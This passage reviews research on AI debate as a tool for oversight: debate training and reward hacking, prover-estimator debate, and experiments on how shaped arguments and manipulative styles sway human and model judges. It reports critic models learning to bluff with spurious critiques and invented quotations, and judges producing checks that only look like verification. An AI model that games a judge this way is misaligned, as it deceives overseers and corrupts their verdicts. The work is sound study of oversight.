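*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference in results largely to the problems used. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge the solutions well. The MATS team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Google DeepMind's researchers regard as artificially weakening it. Google DeepMind's problems were harder, so both debaters still had real skills to learn. Qwen's high success rate on MATH is a plausible reason for more spurious critiques,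 since a critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to report.

The MATS team instead blames the rules of the game, under which the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, had no reason to be honest and always spoke last. They saw the same behaviour with both judges, though it developed more slowly with the stronger one, and they expect it with other models and problems too. They think the reward and the order of turns determine what behaviour training leads to, and that prompts mostly set the starting point.

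Google DeepMind's results favour this second account. Bob also took over its debates when there were no word limits, even though the problems were hard. With a weakened judge, he invented quotations. The MATS team allowed up to 768 tokens per response, several times the length of Google DeepMind's longest critique, so the word limit could explain much of the difference. Speaking last doesn't fully explain the difference, because Google DeepMind's Bob also spoke last in the two-turn debates and did not take over once his critiques were short. Easy problems probably made the takeover worse.

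Nobody has yet tried to separate these causes by training the same debaters on easy and hard problems, with and without a 100-word limit. The MATS team proposes other remedies, such as penalising the critic heavily if the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The penalty would again depend on someone recognising a spurious critique. Simultaneous statements would only stop the critic from saving an attack until the proposer can no longer answer it.

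### Rewarding calibrated doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes prover-estimator debate, which changes the critic's role to address obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can find. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob, the critic, has to pick which of Alice's smaller claims to dispute, and he loses if he can't tell which one is false.

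In the new protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice splits the current claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks the claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong.
4. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one simple enough to check.

Bob no longer has to find the error. Suppose one of the 1,000 claims in Alice's argument is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can assign every claim a 99.9% probability of being true. To exploit his ignorance, Alice has to pick the false claim, where his estimate is badly wrong. If she can't tell it from the others, she will almost certainly pick a true claim, where his estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

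The proof formalises this using computational indistinguishability, which means that no feasible calculation can tell two things apart much better than guessing. In the idealised case, if an argument has *q* parts and Alice obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/*q*². With 1,000 parts, the error is at most one in a million. In the general case, the debaters receive rewards in every round, not only at the end.

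*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises the two guarantees. A prover who makes correct claims and breaks them down properly can expect a positive reward. One who makes incorrect claims can expect a negative reward, provided Bob's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that claims he rates at 70% are true 70% of the time.

The guarantees also require stable arguments, in which a small change in the probability of one part doesn't greatly change the conclusion. This matters because Bob's small doubts about each step add up over a long chain, even if Alice is right about every one. She would do better with three independent arguments for the same conclusion. If each had a 90% chance of being sound, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one was. The design should therefore push an honest prover away from long, fragile chains and towards arguments with some redundancy. Some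 true answers may have no stable argument, and the guarantees don't cover them.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Beth Barnes, whose team had described the problem of obfuscated arguments five years earlier, praised the technical work but did not think the result should greatly reduce anyone's concern about the problem. She was keener to see theory combined with experiments.

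### A first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou then trained language models in these roles on QuALITY questions. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct, and both debaters could read the story. The debaters were Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the prover and estimator had separate copies of the weights. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims by majority vote.

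They trained the estimator with the Brier score, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. If *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and *p* is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, its reward is −(*y* − *p*)². For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the estimator loses 0.21 on average if it answers 70%, 0.25 if it answers 50%, and 0.30 if it answers 100%. Exaggerating doubt therefore lowers the estimator's reward, which it did not do for Google DeepMind's Bob.

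The prover's reward was meant to encourage claims that the estimator misjudged and arguments that led to correct final answers. The researchers updated the estimator in every training iteration and the prover in every fifth. The smallest model trained for up to 100 iterations, so its prover had at most about 20 updates.

During training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and the prover differed little from the untrained model. Larger models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

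In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave almost every claim a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the story. Checking the last claim in such a debate reveals almost nothing about whether the original answer was right, so the prover gets a nearly random reward and has little to learn from.

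Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A reward may favour good arguments at equilibrium without giving real models a way to learn them. They consider the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment can't establish that because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the prover received few updates. Their claim that the agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator is also hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed.

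They didn't test whether the protocol achieves its main purpose either, because they never planted hidden errors or measured obfuscation. The experiment shows that these models could not yet play the game well enough for its rewards to shape their arguments. It leaves open what would happen with a prover that could break a question into relevant parts.

For further work, they first suggest controlling content more directly by replacing free-form claims with a few templates, such as one that requires a quotation as evidence and another that states what follows from it. Templates would make it easier to check whether each claim supports the one above it, but would exclude any argument that doesn't fit. They also suggest training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting both sides learn together.

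## Checking what the shaped arguments do to the judge

An overseer can get the argument they asked for and still get a bad verdict. Suppose the overseer tells Alice to quote the passage with the repeated cough, and she does. One judge may ignore the quotation and keep thinking about Captain Orlu's fee. Another may believe Alice without considering whether the repeated cough is good evidence of a recording, and would have believed a false claim just as easily. A third may side with her because she sounds like an expert. A coder would mark the target as met in all three cases, so the experimenter has to study the judge separately.

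### Three verdicts on one question

To find out what a shaped argument does, an experimenter can collect verdicts on the same question under three conditions:

1. The judge sees the question and the proposed answer, but no argument.
2. The judge also sees the original argument, written without the intervention.
3. The judge sees the shaped argument instead of the original, with the same word limit and speaking order.

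A model can judge all three versions if it starts each one with no memory of the others. People remember what they have read, so the experimenter should randomly assign each person to one version.

The questions should include correct and incorrect answers. In an invented example, a critic comments on 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, and the intervention is an instruction to name the decisive step.

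| | No argument | Original critique | Shaped critique |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 | 50 | 32 |
| Judge's accuracy | 60% | 64% | 64% |

With the shaped critique, the judge rejects 18 more wrong solutions than with the original, but also 18 more correct ones. An experimenter who tested only wrong solutions would report a large improvement, even though the judge had only become more likely to reject any solution, right or wrong.

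If a shaped argument changes the judge's verdict, experimenters can test two more versions of it to help explain why. In the first, they replace the decisive claim with a false one that sounds equally plausible. If the verdict moves just as far, the judge is not checking whether the claim is true. In the second, they keep the claims and change only the wording, so any shift in the verdict comes from presentation.

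Effects on verdicts are harder to detect than effects on content. In an earlier invented example, an instruction made a feature 38 percentage points more common. If the judge changes the verdict in a quarter of the debates that gain the feature, verdicts move by less than 10 points, and the experimenter needs roughly 16 times as many questions to detect the change.

None of the experiments below used all three conditions. Liu and colleagues compared original and rewritten arguments, Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts with and without a critique, and two other teams asked people for their answers before and after a debate.

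### Changing the presentation

The bias experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing presentation alone. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. The participants were recruited online and had not read the story. They read opening statements of fact, then arguments and rebuttals, and chose between the two suspects.

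The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four styles:

| Style | What changed | Estimated shift towards the rewritten side |
|---|---|---:|
| Anchoring | Placement of information introduced earlier, to exploit first impressions | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points |
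| Verbosity | Greater length and one more supporting reason | 11.1 points |

Only the combined shift of 8.6 points was statistically significant. The differences between styles could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.956), so the experiment doesn't show which style is most dangerous. The combined figure understates how much rewriting can change verdicts, because it measures the shift from an unmanipulated debate. The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when the researchers rewrote its arguments and 50% when they rewrote its opponent's, a difference of 17 points.

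Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about half the time overall. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second speaker. The participants' order effect could partly reflect differences between the four detective stories, since each story kept the same speaking order throughout. The 8.6-point estimate is also less certain than its interval suggests, because there were so few stories and the statistical model did not allow for differences between them.

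All of these results concern human judges. The researchers used the six AI judges only to choose which rewrites to keep, so the experiment gives no fair estimate of how susceptible models are.

Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants tried to identify it after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

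Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing remedies from courts and competitive debating, such as a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They did not test this. In their study, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Directing judges' attention to physical evidence might therefore help, but nobody has tested that either, and better judges may simply have noticed it. To test the checklist, researchers could give it to half of the judges and measure whether it reduced the shift without lowering accuracy on the unmanipulated debates.

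### Claims to check or testimony to believe

Elasky and colleagues examined whether model judges checked what a critic told them. They scored samples of judges' written verdicts on whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what the debaters said. The table shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict. The gain is how much the judge's score improved over consultancy.

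| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
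| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant. The checking rates have margins of error of about 10 to 13 points, far too small to explain the drop from 82% to 31%.

The researchers' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a successful case in which a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

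In the other case, a critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, but its row for zero relied on a special case that did not exist in the code, and it confidently dismissed the objection. A table like this can look like verification even when the judge has verified nothing, so anyone classifying these verdicts has to compare the judge's checks with the program.

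We can't tell from the five pairings how much the checking itself mattered, because debate helped in exactly the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge. The gpt-oss judge checked much less once it had a critique, but its score did not fall, presumably because the critic it relied on was about as reliable as the judge was alone. Relying on a critic's claims without checking them would be riskier if training had taught the critic to bluff.

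Judges told to verify arguments don't always verify them well. Under the original prompt, the judge had to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence and find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-35B sometimes invented counterexamples that contained arithmetic mistakes and overruled two debaters who were both right. When the researchers removed these instructions, its score rose by 8 points in consultancy and hardly changed in debate, which halved debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points. Removing them from gpt-oss-20B's prompt lowered its debate score by 5.5 points, partly because it wrote more verdicts in an unreadable format. The checklists that Liu and colleagues propose could likewise help some judges and hurt others.

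A stronger judge also gained less from the critic. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, debate on the same programming transcripts helped by 3 points instead of 14, because the larger model judged solutions much better without a critic.

One objection readers raised in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?* was that this kind of score can improve just because a judge approves fewer answers. If half of the answers are correct, a judge guessing at random scores about 0.40 when it approves 90% of them and 0.50 when it approves half. But in the successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. If the judges had only become stricter, they would have rejected more correct answers too.

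The other objection was that a debate isn't adversarial if the critic may agree with the proposer, and the researchers accepted this. Their results therefore show how judges use an independent reviewer. Judges might find it harder to make good use of a critic with a stake in the verdict.

### When a rebuttal is worth reading

Elasky and colleagues also removed everything after the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, this did not measurably change the judges' scores, and their verdicts stayed the same 94 to 99% of the time. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a rebuttal from Alice helped the weakened judge.

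The two results fit together if a rebuttal mainly helps against false objections that the judge can't check. Elasky and colleagues' critics had not been trained to win, and their mistakes were usually approving a bad solution rather than inventing a flaw in a good one. The proposer therefore had few false objections to answer, and the judges could test the real ones themselves. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Bob had learned to bluff, and the weakened judge could hardly do the mathematics. With the normal judge, the rebuttal did not help in that experiment either.

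The checking rates also suggest that later speeches can affect a judge without changing its accuracy. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked more often after a full debate than after the critic's opening alone. The rates were 31% against 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 53% against 25% for Qwen3-4B. The later speeches may have drawn the judges' attention back to the solution. But these judges also checked somewhat more often when a consultant had defended its answer at length, so the extra text alone may explain the increase.

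Elasky and colleagues measured only finished verdicts and left open whether rebuttals help in training. An experimenter could show critiques from an untrained critic and from a trained Bob to a strong judge and a weak judge, with and without a rebuttal. If the explanation above is right, the rebuttal should help most when the weak judge reads the trained Bob's critiques.

### A coherent line before different judges

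In 2026, Carro and colleagues controlled what the debaters argued by requiring each one to argue from a single coherent general view. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. The debater defending exploratory research had to argue from the false view that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

The study did not isolate the effect of this requirement, because the researchers imposed it on every debate and consultancy. It may have helped judges by stopping the debaters from blurring their positions. It may also have handicapped the false side, since denying that an aircraft existed is harder than defending a mistaken account of government policy. To find out, researchers would have to generate the same debates without the requirement and show both versions to comparable judges.

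People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so random changes of mind alone would have raised their accuracy somewhat. The final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group started higher, at 51.3%, and finished at 48.8%.

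The coherence requirement made another test possible, in which some people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same general topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was close to that of people who answered the question they had read about but not significantly better than chance.

Model judges' scores changed in very different ways when they read debates from the same set. GPT-5.2's score rose, Claude Sonnet 4's fell, and the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The arguments had not changed, so the differences must come from the judges.

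The researchers also gave some judges a true or false general belief about each topic in their instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one. The coherent cases from both sides seem to have given the judge more reasons to keep the belief it was assigned. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct in debate, which raised its accuracy across both beliefs from 50.3% to 60.1%. However, a belief from a prompt may not work like a person's conviction, because the model may only be role-playing.

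Unlike Liu and colleagues, Carro and colleagues tested some remedies. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Among model judges, a forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while discussion raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. An overseer could also keep only the most confident human verdicts. A confidence cut-off of 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

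### Other topics and other people

A study of claims about COVID-19 gives better evidence that debate can help people. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued over 121 claims using reference sources, and the judges could question the debaters. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. They began well above chance, so random changes of mind can't explain the improvement in debates.

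Debate helped both groups about equally, by roughly 7 points:

| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptical judges (4.7 points, not statistically significant, *p* = 0.2). But this difference comes from consultancy, which misled mainstream judges and helped sceptical ones. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end.

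Model judges in this study did better when they imitated people, reaching 78.5% after debate with human-like descriptions and beliefs and 69.8% without them. Carro and colleagues' judges with assigned beliefs did far worse, so giving a judge a point of view has no predictable effect across topics and models.

Neither study changed the debaters' arguments and measured how human judges responded. Both used factual claims with documented answers, and debaters that had not been trained against their judges. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the broader question of where debate stops being useful for oversight.

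People may also lack the knowledge to use a good argument. For example, a precise objection to one line of a program is little use to someone who can't read code. In two earlier pilots described in *NYU code debates update postmortem*, people with no programming experience judged AI debates about what a piece of code would output. The team then dropped the project in that form, and Shah and colleagues describe the findings as mostly negative. They also cite a 2019 suggestion by Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

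Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit that could reveal this problem before an overseer relies on debate. The overseer first uses a small set of questions with known answers to measure whether the critic identifies wrong answers better than the judge alone, then runs some short debates and reads the verdicts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the judge only repeats them, a more carefully shaped critique is unlikely to help.
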